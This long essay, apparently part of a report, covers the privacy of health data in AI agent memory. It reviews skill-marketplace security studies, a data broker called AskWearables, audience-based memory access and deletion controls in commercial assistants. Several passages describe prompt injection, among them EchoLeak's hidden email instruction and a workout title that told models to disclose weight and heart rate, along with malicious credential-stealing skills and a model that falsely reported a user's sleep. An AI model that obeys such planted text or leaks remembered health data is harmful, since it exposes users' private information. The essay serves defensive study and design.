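
### Who else uses or talks to the same agent?

A hosted agent usually identifies its user by her account. If Ana lends her partner her tablet and he asks for a restaurant with good wine, the agent may answer him as if he were Ana and mention that she should perhaps avoid alcohol. Neither of them thought about the agent's memory when she lent him the tablet. OpenAI intends connected health data to cover only the account holder's records and recommends a separate account or project for anyone else's. This prevents two people's records from mixing but doesn't stop someone from using an unlocked device.

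An employer may have official access to an agent that it provides. In ChatGPT Business, administrators do not automatically get access to ordinary private conversations. According to OpenAI, authorized administrators in eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces may be able to obtain conversation records, requests to apps, and information about the responses. The Health feature is available only on personal plans, so Ana's ring data would not sync to her work account. But if she mentioned her thyroid medicine in that account while asking about breakfast, someone at her company might be able to read the message.

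Other agents may ask for information too. New America reports that Walmart plans to build agents that exchange product preferences with customers' agents and automate purchases. Ana might approve a grocery order without expecting her agent to discuss it with the store's. The store's agent could ask why she wants no coffee before 7:30, and a truthful answer would reveal a medical reason.

Strangers can sometimes get information from an agent's memory by sending text that the agent will read. New America describes an incident known as Echoleak, in which a hidden instruction in an email caused an agent to leak private information from earlier conversations. In such a case, the user has only given the agent permission to read her email, and the sender doesn't need an account or an installed skill.

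### What have studies of skill marketplaces found?

In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used software to check skills from two community marketplaces, and it flagged at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. They collected 42,447 skills in December 2025 and analyzed 31,132 after removing duplicates, very short entries and other unsuitable material. In 13.3% of the analyzed skills, the software found patterns that could send sensitive data to outsiders. In 11.8%, it found patterns that could give a skill more privileges than its purpose required.

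Compared with labels that the researchers assigned by hand, 86.7% of the software's flags were correct, and it found 82.5% of the real cases. If those rates hold for the whole collection, the two kinds of error nearly cancel out:

26.1% × 0.867 / 0.825 ≈ 27%.

The study's vulnerability figures are hard to interpret because they count deliberate theft together with overly broad file access and failure to specify which version of a software library to use. Security-testing tools had the highest rate (67.4%) in a smaller sample, partly because their legitimate work resembles an attack. The researchers judged the patterns in 5.2% of skills serious enough to strongly suggest malicious intent, but they did not run the skills to confirm it.

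A later study, *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), did run suspicious skills. It collected 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces in January 2026, and a scan picked out 4,287 as suspicious. The researchers ran these in isolated environments containing fake login keys as bait and monitored their use of files and the network. Of the 762 that behaved suspiciously, they confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. One actor, who imitated known brands, was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious skills.

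The 0.16% figure is better evidence of malice than the 5.2% figure, but it is probably too low because the researchers did not run the other 94,093 skills and could have missed malicious skills that waited past the 60-second limit to act. Within 30 days of their report, 147 of the 157 malicious skills were gone.

The share of skills that are malicious is also a poor measure of how many people they reach, because one popular malicious skill can do more damage than hundreds that nobody installs. Li, Wu and colleagues describe a campaign in July 2026 that stole login keys and similar credentials from programmers' computers and accumulated more than 1.7 million installations before it was disrupted.

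Chen, Zhang and colleagues looked specifically for leaked credentials, such as passwords and access keys. They took a random sample of 17,022 skills from one of the same marketplaces in February 2026 and found leaks in 520 (3.1%). They classified 83 of the 520 as malicious, or about 0.5% of the sample. This is three times the share in the January study, which used a different method.

The three studies are not fully independent, because several of the same researchers worked on all of them and all three used the marketplace SkillsMP. They describe community marketplaces from December 2025 to February 2026, before much of the growth in skills. The results may not apply to the directories that OpenAI and Anthropic run.

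### Does any of this evidence concern health data?

None of the three studies measured how many skills access a user's health records or an agent's memory of her body. Liu, Chen and colleagues list conversation content, which could include health details, among the things attackers may want. But their test used login keys as bait, so a skill that looked only for medical notes would have found nothing to steal.

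The findings still matter for Ana, because a script that can read a file of passwords can usually read a memory file in the same account. They show that skills could obtain her entries, but not how often they do. The closest evidence on actual access to health-related data is Zufferey and colleagues' survey of fitness tracker owners, most of whom were still sharing data with at least one app they no longer used. The survey did not cover agents.

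Researchers could measure access to memory fairly directly by adapting the January experiment. They could put an invented user's medicine, sleep record and running route on the test machine, then count the skills that open or transmit this information when their tasks don't require it.

### Theft, carelessness and lawful over-collection

Login keys are an obvious target for a thief who publishes a skill to take data without the user noticing, because they give access to money or other accounts. Health entries may be less useful to someone attacking thousands of strangers, but "may be pregnant" or "runs alone at 6:30" could be valuable to a stalker or an abusive partner. A study that counts only stolen login keys would miss a skill someone wrote to spy on one person.

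In Chen, Zhang and colleagues' sample, carelessness accounted for 84.0% of 1,708 credential problems, far more than theft. The most frequent mistake was an ordinary programming habit, having a script print values to check that it works. An agent passes all of that printed output to the model. If the planner printed Ana's sleep record for this reason, her self-hosted agent could send it to an outside model provider, although neither she nor the developer intended that.

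Carelessly leaked data can also remain exposed after developers fix the source. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that credentials that developers had removed from 107 original projects remained in more than 50 independent copies. Ana could change a leaked password, but she would have no similar remedy if a leak revealed that she takes thyroid medicine.

A developer can lawfully and deliberately collect more data than an app needs. The planner's developer, for example, could ask for four weeks of sleep data that the planner does not need, disclose this in the privacy policy and obtain Ana's consent. A security scan looks for hidden or dangerous behavior, so it could easily pass an app that does exactly what it declares.

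Christakis sees the same tendency in the large companies' health products, which aim to gather as much health data from as many sources as possible. More data can improve the advice, but it also benefits the company. Amazon, for example, directs users toward its own clinics and pharmacy. It also becomes difficult for users to switch companies once they have connected years of records to one.

Marketplaces can remove malicious skills, and developers can fix carelessly written ones. Neither step stops an app that openly requests too much data, so Ana's agent would have to refuse the request.

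## How can access be limited to what a question needs?

An agent can grant part of a request for data. A training skill that asks for four weeks of Ana's sleep data may need only one fact about last night. If her agent can work out that fact and share nothing else, the skill stays useful and its developer learns little about her.

Limiting access is meant to reduce exposure, which occurs when personal data reaches the input of a model or skill that does not need it. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue in *AskWearables* that exposure is a harm even before leakage, which occurs when the agent sends the data out. Suppose Ana asks how she slept last night, and her agent reads six weeks of heart rate, workouts and body weight to answer. Its reply may mention only last night, but the model's provider has received the other data too, a hidden instruction in the data could make the model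 repeat it, and models do not reliably withhold what they have read.

The harm is smaller if the provider already stores the same record. Even then, engineers can measure and limit exposure before the model runs, whereas leakage also depends on the model, its instructions and any attacker.

### Sending answers instead of records

Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues (2002) proposed in *Hippocratic Databases* that a database should store personal information with its purpose and run only the queries that fit that purpose. In their example of an invented online bookseller, the shipping program can read a customer's address but not the credit card number. The database keeps purchase details for a month, or longer if the customer has agreed to another use, such as book recommendations.

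A purpose must be specific to limit access effectively. Agrawal and colleagues imagine a customer who accepts marketing calls on his home phone but not on his business phone. A database that records only "accepts marketing calls" could give out both numbers. Similarly, if Ana lets a skill use her data "for training", that permission should cover her sleep data but not her question about chest pain.

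A purpose-bound database still releases the underlying record when the purpose of a request is permitted. *openPDS* (de Montjoye, Shmueli and colleagues, 2014) describes a personal data store that avoids this through a method called SafeAnswers. An app installs a small program in the user's store, and the program reads the raw data inside a sandbox and sends back only the result. A music service, for example, would receive the name of the next song but not the location and activity data used to choose it. Before the program is installed, the user would see which data it reads and examples of the answers it may send.

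The app's developer writes that program, so someone has to check that it does not send back too much data. De Montjoye and colleagues listed automating this check among the problems they had yet to solve.

### How AskWearables works

AskWearables avoids that problem because outside developers do not write any of the computation. It is a broker, a program that sits between a person's wearable data and any agent or skill that asks about it. A question passes through five steps:

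1. A language model called the planner turns the question into a structured query, which names a metric, an operation (such as an average or a trend) and a period. The planner sees the question, the date and a catalog of 15 metrics and eight operations, but none of the stored data. It refuses questions that do not fit the catalog.
2. A gate, which is ordinary code, compares the query with the grant, the user's permission for one agent to obtain named data for a named purpose and period. The gate can shorten the period, reduce the detail or deny the request.
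3. Tested code computes the answer, so no language model does the arithmetic.
4. The agent receives a short packet with the answer and any warnings about the data, such as "3 of 7 days have no steps data".
5. The broker writes a receipt, a record of what it released or refused, to whom and when. Each receipt is linked to the one before, so that later tampering would show.

Each grant has one of five purposes: scheduling, training advice, sleep coaching, general wellness or personal research. The user sets the purpose when she consents, and the gate ignores any purpose stated in a request. A scheduling skill therefore cannot get more data by listing sleep coaching as its purpose. The broker also rejects questions about blood glucose, menstrual cycle tracking, heart rhythm recordings and sleep apnea.

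### One question at four levels of detail

The gate can release an answer at four levels: a flag (yes or no), a bucket (a rough comparison with the user's own normal range), values, or raw data. Suppose Ana's training skill sends the query "Did she sleep enough to train hard today?" "Enough" is a judgment, so the skill has to define it before code can compute an answer. In this invented example, the threshold is six hours. Ana slept 5 hours 10 minutes last night. Her median over the past four weeks is 5 hours 50 minutes, and the middle half of her nights lasted between 5 hours 30 minutes and 6 hours 10 minutes.

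| Level | What the skill receives | What else its developer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 0, flag | "Under six hours: yes" | Almost nothing from one answer |
| 1, bucket | "Slightly below her usual sleep" | That last night was unusual for her |
| 2, values | "5 h 10 min" | Her sleep pattern, after a few weeks of asking |
| 3, raw | The sensor samples and details of the night | When she goes to bed, wakes and gets up |

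The word "slightly" comes from a formula. Last night was 20 minutes below Ana's usual range, which is 40 minutes wide, so the distance is 20/40 = 0.5. AskWearables describes a distance of up to 0.5 as slight, up to 1.5 as moderate and anything more as far from usual.

The gate releases only as much detail as the type of question needs, and less if the grant doesn't allow that much. If Ana's grant allows values, the skill gets a yes or no for whether she slept under six hours and a number for how long she slept. If the grant allows nothing more detailed than buckets, the question of how long she slept returns only "below usual". Kodathala and colleagues chose a vaguer answer over a refusal because a refused agent tends to rephrase the question and try again.

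For Ana, the flag is more useful than the bucket. She usually sleeps under six hours, so after a typical short night the bucket would be "within usual", and the skill might tell her to run sprints. The flag can also be more revealing. Her manager would learn from it that she slept under six hours, while "slightly below usual" could describe someone who normally sleeps nine hours. The levels rank answers by detail, which is only a rough guide to their sensitivity.

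With openPDS, the skill could work with even less data. Its rule for choosing a workout would run inside Ana's store and return only "easy session".

### How well did the broker perform?

Kodathala and colleagues tested nine models on 100 questions about ten invented people, each with 45 days of data. They tested every model with three designs. With raw context, the model received the whole record with each question. With open tools, it could fetch any data, as current wearable connectors allow. With AskWearables, it could only send questions to the broker. The researchers also tested the three designs on PHIA, a public set of questions about wearable data written by another team.

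| Result | Raw context | Open tools | AskWearables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, invented people | 83% | 82% | 97% |
| Health data the model received per question (median) | 11,630 characters | 666 characters | 934 characters |
| Privacy tests with a leak | 55.0% | 23.7% | 0.3% |
| Correct answers, PHIA | 56% | 55% | 50% |
| PHIA questions beyond the broker's operations that the model declined to answer | 48% | 48% | 84% |

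Accuracy improved mostly for weaker models. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 63% with raw context to 98%, because it no longer had to add up columns of numbers or detect that a phone and a watch had counted the same steps. Claude Fable 5.2 went from 98% to 100%, a change too small to be meaningful. The average gain of 14 percentage points also falls to about 7 without the cases where the model reached its output limit before answering and those about trends in heart rate variability, where the answer key happened to match the broker's own rule.

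Open tools delivered slightly less data than the broker, because a model usually fetched a few days of one metric. But they gave the model access to more than the broker did. With one more request, it could have fetched the rest of the record, including any notes attached to workouts.

The leak figures come from 300 runs per design, in four situations. In one, the user asked for a message to their manager that used their sleep data to explain why a meeting should move. The message contained sleep figures or other health data in 41% of runs with raw context and 35% with open tools. Arguably, some of these were not leaks, because the user had asked the assistant to use the data. In another situation, the title of a workout contained an instruction to add the user's weight and resting heart rate to a summary for a coach. Models with raw context followed it, or disclosed those figures anyway,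 in 72% of runs.

AskWearables leaked once in 300 runs, when a small model falsely told the manager that the user had slept "about 5 hours" after receiving a packet with no hours in it. A low rate was almost inevitable because in all four situations the grant withheld every figure that would have counted as a leak. The result shows that the gate worked as programmed, but not how much would leak under the grants that ordinary users would approve. The three most advanced models also leaked in at most one of 20 runs with any design, so nearly all of the difference between designs came from the six open models.

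On PHIA, the broker made strong models worse. GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 65% with raw context to 45% with the broker, and Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 67% to 52%. The most common cause was the gate's choice of level. When a question asked for the number of days on which the user had met a condition, the code computed the count, but the gate released only a yes or no. Another common cause was a narrow grant. Some questions asked about "heart rate", which the grant did not cover, when their author meant resting heart rate, which it did.

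The researchers then let the gate release counts, made each denial name a related metric that the grant allowed, and revised the planner's instructions. On new PHIA questions, six open models averaged 55% with the broker, the same as with raw context. When scored by PHIA's own answer key, the broker still trailed raw context, at 40% against 47%, partly because the key counts "the last seven days" as eight. The strongest open models still did better with the whole record. The 84% in the table is less impressive than it looks, because a model with the full record could have computed answers to 26 of the 60 questions that the broker was supposed to decline.

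Kodathala and colleagues work for Sports Vision AI, a sports-data company, and designed both the broker and the main test, but they published the unfavorable results along with the code. They also tried questions on recordings from 16 real people, where the six open models averaged about 76% with raw context, 83% with the original broker and 88% after the changes. The team made the last changes after seeing the earlier results on the same questions, so the 88% may be somewhat too high.

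### Who is in the conversation?

AskWearables handles numbers from devices. Ana's medicine, her run and her question about chest pain are sentences in the agent's memory, and they need a different control. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes one for agents that talk with other people as well as their owner. Each memory entry carries an audience, meaning everyone who was present when the agent recorded it. Before the agent assembles the model's input, software identifies the current viewers and admits an entry only if all of them belonged to its audience. In symbols, for viewers V and audience A, the condition is

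V ⊆ A.

Suppose Ana told her agent about the medicine in private, and discussed the 6:30 run in a chat that included her friend Ben.

| Who is in the conversation now | Medicine (audience: Ana) | Run (audience: Ana and Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Admitted | Admitted |
| Ana and Ben | Left out | Admitted |
| Ana, Ben and her manager | Left out | Left out |
| Unclear | Left out | Left out |

The software gets the list of viewers, such as the members of a group chat, from the channel. If that information is missing or contradictory, the software gives the model only public entries. The model never receives an entry that fails the test, so nobody can trick it into repeating that entry.

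Many memory systems label entries by user instead. Liu points out that such a label doesn't show whether Ben told the agent something in private or in a group. The audience rule also limits the damage from false entries, because one planted in a group chat can mislead the group's members, including Ana, but cannot reach anyone else.

In 79 invented scenarios, the software admitted no forbidden entry and kept every permitted one. All 16 scenarios that tested the fallback to public entries came out as intended. The perfect score follows from the rule, which is a simple membership check and doesn't depend on a model's judgment. The test does show that the software applied the rule consistently across recent messages, long-term summaries and a network of linked facts. A summary that blends facts from several audiences has no single audience to check, so the software withholds it from everyone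 except the owner. Memory synthesis produces such blends, so an agent that relies on it would have little to use in shared conversations.

The rule would not have stopped the message to Ana's landlord. She asks for that message in private, so she is the only viewer, and the model may read everything about her. A developer could count the recipient of a message as a viewer, but Liu excludes the agent's actions from the study. The rule also does not depend on the task. When Ana works alone on a job application, the model may read her sleep record, just as it may when she plans a workout.

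It can also block too much. If Ana tells Ben and her coach about an injury in separate chats, the agent cannot mention it when all three talk together, even though they all know. Liu accepts this drawback because software that inferred who knows what would sometimes be wrong.

### Separate memories for separate parts of life

Ana could also divide her memory by subject. In August 2025, ChatGPT added project-only memory, which Willison, in *ChatGPT release notes*, called the memory feature he had most wanted. Chats in such a project can draw on one another but not on outside memories, and other chats can't draw on anything in the project. If Ana keeps her training in one project and her job applications in another, details about her sleep can't end up in a cover letter, even if the model has poor judgment.

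This works well for activities people plan as separate, but less well for passing remarks like Ana's about her thyroid medicine. OpenAI's earlier health space had the same weakness. According to *What is ChatGPT Health*, ChatGPT might offer to move a health question from an ordinary chat into the space, so the separation depended on ChatGPT recognizing the question and the user agreeing to move it.

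A project separates information by subject but not by person. OpenAI lets users share projects, and everyone in a shared project works from the same conversation history. If Ana invites Ben into her training project, he may find her remarks about sleep there.

A simpler method keeps one memory but sorts it under headings such as "health" and "employment". *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* tested this on seven models with the PersistBench cases, in which unrelated memories can distort an answer. With a plain list of memories, the models failed in 56.2% of cases on average. The best version, in which software could add new headings to suit the user, lowered that rate by 8.8 percentage points. Headings helped least with memories that fit under several of them, such as Ana's morning run.

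The small effect is unsurprising, because headings may improve the model's judgment but it still reads every entry. Filtering entries by similarity to the question cut failures much further, to 24.4%. But as in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, the model also failed to use relevant memories more often, with the rate rising from 23.3% to 71.3%. For example, a similarity filter may miss the crucial connection between "thyroid medicine" and "is this calcium tablet safe?" because they have few words in common.

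### Keeping the data at home

Self-hosting also limits access, because fewer companies hold the record. HiMe, the self-hosted health agent that Liu and colleagues built, can use local models with little loss of accuracy. The two best local models answered 91% of numerical questions correctly, compared with 94% for the best hosted model, and a local model with only 9 billion parameters reached 87%. Speed may be a bigger obstacle, since the researchers timed the local models on a data-center chip that few people have at home.

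The data can still leave by other routes. HiMe can send its replies through WeChat or Telegram, so a report on Ana's sleep may pass through a messaging company's servers. Self-hosting also doesn't limit what the agent and its skills can read. Without a gate, Ana could expose more to an add-on at home than she would through a hosted service.

Some systems combine local storage with a cloud model. *MemPrivacy* (2026) replaces private details with labeled placeholders before text goes to the cloud, then restores the real values on the user's device. The cloud model might receive the information that Ana takes "medication 1" at 7:00 and plan her morning without receiving the drug's name. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026) presents a similar system, SP-Mem, which stores exact values apart from the searchable memory and restores them only when the task needs them and the user has authorized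 it.

Placeholders work well for tasks that only copy a detail, such as filling in a form, but they are much less useful when the model has to reason about it. No model can determine whether calcium interferes with "medication 1", so SP-Mem would have to release the medication's name for that question. The difficulty is then recognizing which questions need the name.

AskWearables requires users to trust whoever runs the broker and the companies that host its models. The planner receives the questions but not the data, and a question like "Has her temperature been high long enough to suggest pregnancy?" reveals a good deal before any code has run. Ana could avoid this by running both the broker and the planner at home.

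### Rebuilding the record from small answers

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal an exact figure if a skill can ask enough questions. Suppose the training skill may receive only flags, and its developer wants to know exactly how long Ana slept. The developer assumes it was between four and eight hours. The skill asks whether she slept under six hours (yes), under five (no), under five and a half (yes) and under five and a quarter (yes). These four answers narrow the time to a 15-minute range. Each further answer halves the range, and since 2⁸ = 256 is more than the 240 minutes between four and eight hours, eight answers are enough to find the exact minute.

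AskWearables can limit how many packets an agent receives per day, but Kodathala and colleagues did not use that limit in their experiment or try to rebuild a record. A limit of three flags a day would keep the skill from learning Ana's sleep to the minute, but it would still learn it to within half an hour. Two skills from the same developer could also get around the limit by dividing the questions between them.

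De Montjoye and colleagues anticipated both problems in 2014. They suggested watching for sudden changes in what an app asks, adding random errors to the answers, or refusing queries that overlap too much with earlier ones. But random errors would sometimes lead Ana to train hard after a bad night, and a refusal that depends on the data can itself reveal something about the data. AskWearables avoids this second problem by basing its daily limit only on the number of packets already released.

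Coarse answers can also support a sensitive inference. The broker refuses questions about menstrual cycles, but a skill with access to temperature and resting heart rate could receive "above usual" for both, two weeks in a row. Those answers contain no numbers, yet they provide most of the evidence behind Ana's entry (d). Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that their gate classifies data by type and does not check what an answer implies.

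### Broad grants and later misuse

A gate enforces a grant whether or not the grant is sensible. In the experiment, the researchers wrote a narrow grant for each role. Ana would more likely see a grant that the skill's developer had proposed, and she would probably accept it to start training. If it covers every metric in full detail for "general wellness", the gate will block very little. Expiry dates would help with permissions that people forget to withdraw, but not in the first week, when a skill could already copy months of data.

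None of these systems controls how an answer is used after its release. The developer of the training skill can store Ana's flags, combine them with data from other sources or sell them to an insurer. The audience rule has the same limit, since Ben can repeat to anyone what the agent properly told him. A few flags are worth less to a buyer than four weeks of heart-rate data, so releasing less reduces the possible damage. Whether the developer may sell the flags depends on the promises it made to Ana and on the law.

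## How can users check, correct and delete what is remembered?

Gates and grants limit what a skill can obtain from now on. They don't tell Ana what her agent has already written down about her. To find out, she would have to audit its memory, and a full audit would answer six questions:

- What does the agent hold about her?
- Where did each entry come from?
- What has the agent inferred from it?
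- Who has read it?
- When has the agent used it?
- If she deleted it, is it really gone?

A deleted entry can return if its source remains. For example, if Ana deletes "may be pregnant" from the agent's memory but keeps the chat in which the agent first suggested it, the agent could write the entry again.

### What ChatGPT shows and deletes

ChatGPT's memory summary is only a partial answer to the first question, because it may leave out details that OpenAI considers unsuitable for it. A guess about a pregnancy could well be one of them, so even if the summary doesn't mention pregnancy, Ana can't conclude that ChatGPT holds no such guess.

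A ChatGPT user can correct the memory summary by typing in a text field or highlighting a passage. She may also see an option called "Don't mention this again", which is easy to mistake for deletion. It makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up but deletes nothing at the source. The option suits someone who doesn't want reminders of a miscarriage but isn't worried about other people reading about it.

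Below an answer, ChatGPT sometimes shows a feature called Sources, which can list the past chats, saved memories, files or emails it used. Ana can open these and delete some of them. Sources is the closest thing ChatGPT has to a record of where an entry came from and when it was used. But it covers only one answer at a time, and OpenAI warns that it may not show every factor behind that answer.

Removing a fact from ChatGPT can take five steps. Ana may have to delete it from the memory summary, delete a separate saved memory, delete every chat that mentions it (including archived ones), remove any files that contain it, and disconnect the app it came from. Each step can leave the other copies in place. If she disconnects her ring's app, for example, ChatGPT gets no new readings but keeps the conversations about the old ones. If she turns memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may make new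 memories from the chats still in her history. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

Some of this separation makes sense, because a user who clears out old chats may want to keep the record of her allergy. But ChatGPT has no command that deletes a fact everywhere it is stored.

### Claude, Gemini and files at home

Anthropic promises more visibility, since everything Claude remembers is supposed to be in topic files that users can edit. Users who have let Claude remember health information can also delete it in one step by turning off memory for sensitive topics, which removes the sensitive entries already saved. This would delete the entry about Ana's medicine but might leave the one about her run by the river.

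Deleting a chat, however, does not remove the memory entries Claude made from it, though it did under Claude's older memory design. On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats, so a fact that Ana has deleted from memory could come back from the original conversation unless she deletes that conversation too or turns the search off.

Google added a memory summary page to Gemini in November. The page sorts personal details into categories such as relationships and work, lets users edit or remove them, and keeps a history of changes (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*). Officially, users can see the summary only while a setting called Keep Activity is on, which lets Google store their chats. According to Google's page on activity controls, if they turn the setting off, Google still keeps new chats for up to 72 hours, and Gemini loses its connection to Gmail, Maps and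 several other apps.

In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, Ellis (2026) told Gemini to remove the fact that she has two cats. Gemini could no longer give the number of cats, but it retained the fact that she had changed her memory summary regarding cats. If Ana removed "may be pregnant" and Gemini retained a change regarding pregnancy, anyone using her account could learn nearly as much as before.

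Removing facts that came from a connected app takes two steps. As of March, Google told users to delete the chats containing the information and disconnect the app, because Gemini could otherwise find it again in either the chats or the app. If the user deleted an email instead, Gemini's answers might not change for days.

An agent's memory is easiest to inspect when it is kept in files on the user's own machine, but only if the user knows about every file. For *MemoSync* (2026), 12 developers who work with AI coding agents showed researchers what their agents might remember by opening conversation logs, configuration files, automatically extracted memories and the project's own code. A person who doesn't program would probably check only the first file with "memory" in its name.

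Self-hosted software can also hide a memory without erasing it. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) reviewed the code of 12 companion agents that people run themselves. One of them, Ombre-Brain, can move memories with low scores to an archive. According to the review, this changes how accessible the memories are but does not show that they have been deleted.

The table compares the products on the six questions. "No" means that the companies' help pages describe no such feature.

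| Question | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Files at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it hold? | Summary, may omit details | Full list of topics | Summary by category | Everything, if she finds every file |
| Where did an entry come from? | Sources, under some answers | Links to past chats, in some answers | A source label, under some answers | Only if the software notes it |
| What did the agent infer from it? | No | No | No | Only if the software notes it |
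| Who has read it? | No | No | No | Only with extra logging |
| When did the agent use it? | Sources, one answer at a time | Links, one answer at a time | The label, one answer at a time | Only if the software keeps a log |
| Is it gone? | No check across all copies | No check across all copies | No check across all copies | She can search the files and backups |

Even the partial answers can be wrong. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* says that Gemini may occasionally show its "Your saved info" label by mistake.

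### Do people understand these controls?

For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, all under 30, about how they thought an assistant's memory worked, using ChatGPT's as the main example. Some participants thought that memory lasted only as long as one conversation. Others thought that their chats went into the model's training data. A third group, often with technical experience, described software that summarizes conversations and picks out points to keep, which is roughly right. Many admitted that they didn't know. An AI researcher had never used the memory function, and one participant was unsure whether it existed.

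Users who believe that memory ends with the chat have no reason to open a memory page, and may mention an illness assuming that closing the window clears it. Users may also see no point in deleting anything if they believe that every remark becomes part of the model. Both beliefs are understandable, because chatbots did forget between conversations until recently, and OpenAI may use both chats and remembered information for training if the user's settings allow it.

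A sample of eighteen young, mostly university-educated people can't show how common each belief is. But Zaman and Hoque, reviewing earlier research, also report that most users assume what they disclose stays within one session.

Participants in the interviews protected themselves mainly by withholding or disguising details, or by avoiding the tool for some purposes. When Zhang and colleagues asked what they wanted instead, participants described giving consent when the system saves something, a place to edit and delete entries, limits on use, and control over what the system had inferred. Of these, control over inferences is the least available in current products.

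People seem to understand a delete button. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) found that users generally responded less well to controls meant to prevent a problem, such as a memory switch, anonymous chat or an opt-out from training, than to controls that delete data. The researchers attribute this mainly to participants' unclear or wrong ideas about what the preventive controls did to their data. A memory switch made people feel less protected and less willing to use the chatbot, perhaps because it was the first sign that the chatbot had a memory.

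The honest control made the product less attractive, which gives companies a reason to avoid offering it. Users put the most confidence in deletion, the control whose effect they are least able to check.

### Why deleted facts come back

Software often stores a fact more than once. An agent may keep Ana's original message, a summary of the conversation, and a numerical version of each for searching. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to the other copies when software deletes the original.

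The researchers took 500 chat histories from a public test set and planted invented secrets in them, such as "my private session token is XQ7-VIOLET-3829". The codes were random, so a model could repeat one only if it came from the memory. They then tried to extract the secrets by asking for them directly, asking what the agent remembered about the user, and posing as developers who wanted a dump of its data.

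Summarizing the messages helped protect secrets. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, revealed 73% of the codes when its memory held the original messages, but 29% when it held only summaries of key personal facts, because the summaries left out most of the codes. The share of ordinary questions it answered correctly fell only from 57% to 52%.

To measure deletion, Chen and colleagues define a Forgetting Residue Score. After the software deletes a secret, they repeat the same three attempts and record, for each layer of memory, the share of secrets that still come out. The score is the result for the worst layer:

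FRS = max(residue in original messages, residue in summaries).

If none of 50 deleted secrets can be recovered from the original messages but 10 can be recovered from the summaries, the score is 10/50, or 20%. A score of zero means the attempts recovered nothing from any layer.

| What the software deletes | Memory of original messages | Memory of key-fact summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 21% |
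| The original messages only | 0% | 21% |
| The copies in the summaries as well | 0% | 0% |

These are the results for Gemma, and GPT-4o-mini behaved similarly. The score was also 21% when the software deleted nothing, so deleting the original had no measurable effect on the secrets that had reached the summaries. The other 79% of secrets had never reached the summaries.

Removing the secret from the summary brought the score to zero in every setting the researchers tried. This was true whether the software rewrote the summary from the cleaned conversation, dropped the affected part or replaced the secret with a marker saying "redacted".

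The deletion test used only 50 histories, and Chen and colleagues point out that its random codes are unlike the facts people want to delete. Software can find every copy of "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" by searching for the exact text, but a search for "may be pregnant" would miss the same fact if it had been reworded as "avoiding alcohol for now". A summary is also more likely to keep a mention of pregnancy than a meaningless code, so the residue for health facts could be higher than 21%.

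Deleting a chat with Claude currently does not delete the entries made from it. This is similar to the case in the middle row of the table, except that Claude's users can see those entries and delete them separately.

Many people will simply tell the agent to forget something. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 invented users, whose conversations contained 135 requests to forget. Some requests covered a single fact, and some covered a whole category, such as everything medical. Others covered a conclusion that the user had never stated but that followed from facts in memory. Each conversation also had a version without the requests, so that a system got no credit for forgetting something it had never stored.

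The study tested six memory systems with up to three models each. To pass, a system had to stop revealing the fact it was asked to delete, resist five kinds of trick question, keep the user's unrelated facts, and still be able to learn a new fact of the same kind. The best combination of system and model passed 2 of 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed none.

That standard is strict, but the systems also did badly on plain questions. With the model GPT-5.6-Luna, the memory product Mem0 appeared to have forgotten the fact in only 8.5% of cases. Another, LangMem, reached 37.9% but also lost unrelated facts, including a street address. Often the request never triggered a deletion. The simplest system had no way to delete anything, so it stored "please forget my address" as another message about the address.

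Asking for a correction appeared to work better. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 62% of the time. But the old value usually remained in memory, and the systems revealed it when asked trick questions. If Ana told such a system that she isn't pregnant, it would probably stop saying that she might be, but it would still have the guess in memory.

Xie and colleagues used invented conversations and a model as judge to test memory software that developers build into agents. They did not test the delete buttons in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which may well work better than asking in a chat. It therefore makes sense for Ana to use the button and, if she does ask in a chat, to check the memory page afterwards.

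### What receipts would add

None of the three hosted products shows Ana who has read an entry. Receipts like those of the AskWearables broker could. An invented extract from Ana's receipts might look like this:

| No. | Date | Who asked | Question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 3 April | Training skill | Did she sleep under six hours? | Released: yes |
| 42 | 4 April | Her agent | Is her skin temperature unusual? | Released: above usual |
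| 43 | 4 April | Her agent | Is her resting heart rate unusual? | Released: above usual |
| 44 | 9 April | Breakfast planner | How did she sleep over four weeks? | Refused: not in its grant |

From this list Ana can see that the planner tried to get more than she had allowed, which would be a good reason to remove the planner. She can also see where entry (d) probably came from. In the design by Kodathala and colleagues, each answer the agent receives carries the identifier of its receipt. Their system stops there, but if the agent also saved receipt numbers 42 and 43 with its conclusion, Ana could trace the guess to its exact evidence, and software could find every conclusion based on readings she no longer wants used.

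The broker links its receipts with hashes. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a text, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different code. Each receipt includes the hash of the one before:

hash of receipt n = H(contents of receipt n, hash of receipt n − 1).

If someone changed receipt 42 afterwards, its hash would no longer match the one stored in receipt 43. The broker's operator could still recalculate every hash from 42 onward, so the chain protects Ana against the operator only if she or someone else has kept a copy of a later hash.

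Receipts cover only what passes through the broker. A skill that opens a memory file directly leaves none, and no receipt records what a developer later did with an answer. The list of receipts is also sensitive, because a partner who read lines 42 and 43 might guess what the agent had been trying to find out.

### Ana audits entry (d)

Suppose that Ana's agent is ChatGPT, that it has kept all six entries, and that she has noticed it suggesting alcohol-free drinks.

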